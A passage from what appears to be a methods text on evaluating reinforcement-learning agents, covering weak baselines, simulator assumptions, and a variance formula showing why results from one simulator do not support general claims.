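The settings of a baseline can cause the same problem. In Corazza and colleagues' traffic task, a neural-network agent that sees the last four observations averaged 46.1 points, compared with 64.2 for the new method, and every one of the new method's 50 seeds beat every seed of that agent. They then searched for fixed patterns of traffic lights that need no more memory than four observations, and the best one scored 63.2. The neural network had failed to learn a strategy that was available to it, and they conclude that their main comparison does not show that good control requires tracking the hidden cause. The 50 seeds could not have revealed this failure because they all shared the network's design and training settings.

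A simulator's assumptions can also change which method wins or by how much. Krishnamachari's scheduling advantage shrinks when the workload contains fewer very long jobs. In the customer-service study, the agent sees a marker wherever part of a message is missing, but real customers don't mark what they forget to mention. Bao and colleagues list this as a limitation and say they have not tested whether their method's gains carry over to other simulated customers.

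The variance formula from earlier sections extends to this case. Let γ be the standard deviation of a method's true advantage across the simulators that a researcher could reasonably have used, and let δ be the standard deviation of the advantage measured from one pair of runs in one simulator. With S simulators and n pairs of runs in each, the variance of the average advantage is

γ²/S + δ²/(S × n)

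Suppose γ is 5 points and δ is 8. With 50 pairs of runs in one simulator, the standard error is 1.1 for a claim about that simulator but 5.1 for a claim about all such simulators. The larger error can't be detected from the data, because γ can't be estimated from a single simulator. Spreading the same 50 pairs over five simulators lowers the larger error to 2.5. The number of simulators matters for a general claim just as the number of training runs matters for a claim about a method.

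Few studies can use many simulators, and writing a second one independently takes time. An easier step is to vary the assumptions that seem most likely to matter, such as the workload, the behaviour of simulated people or the length of an episode, and to report where the result changes. No number of simulators can replace comparison with real data, because they may all share the same wrong assumption. Without that comparison, the sentence that reports the result should name the simulator. For example, the training runs can support "the agent kept simulated patients healthier in one diabetes simulator", but not "the agent kept patients healthier", which is a claim about medicine.
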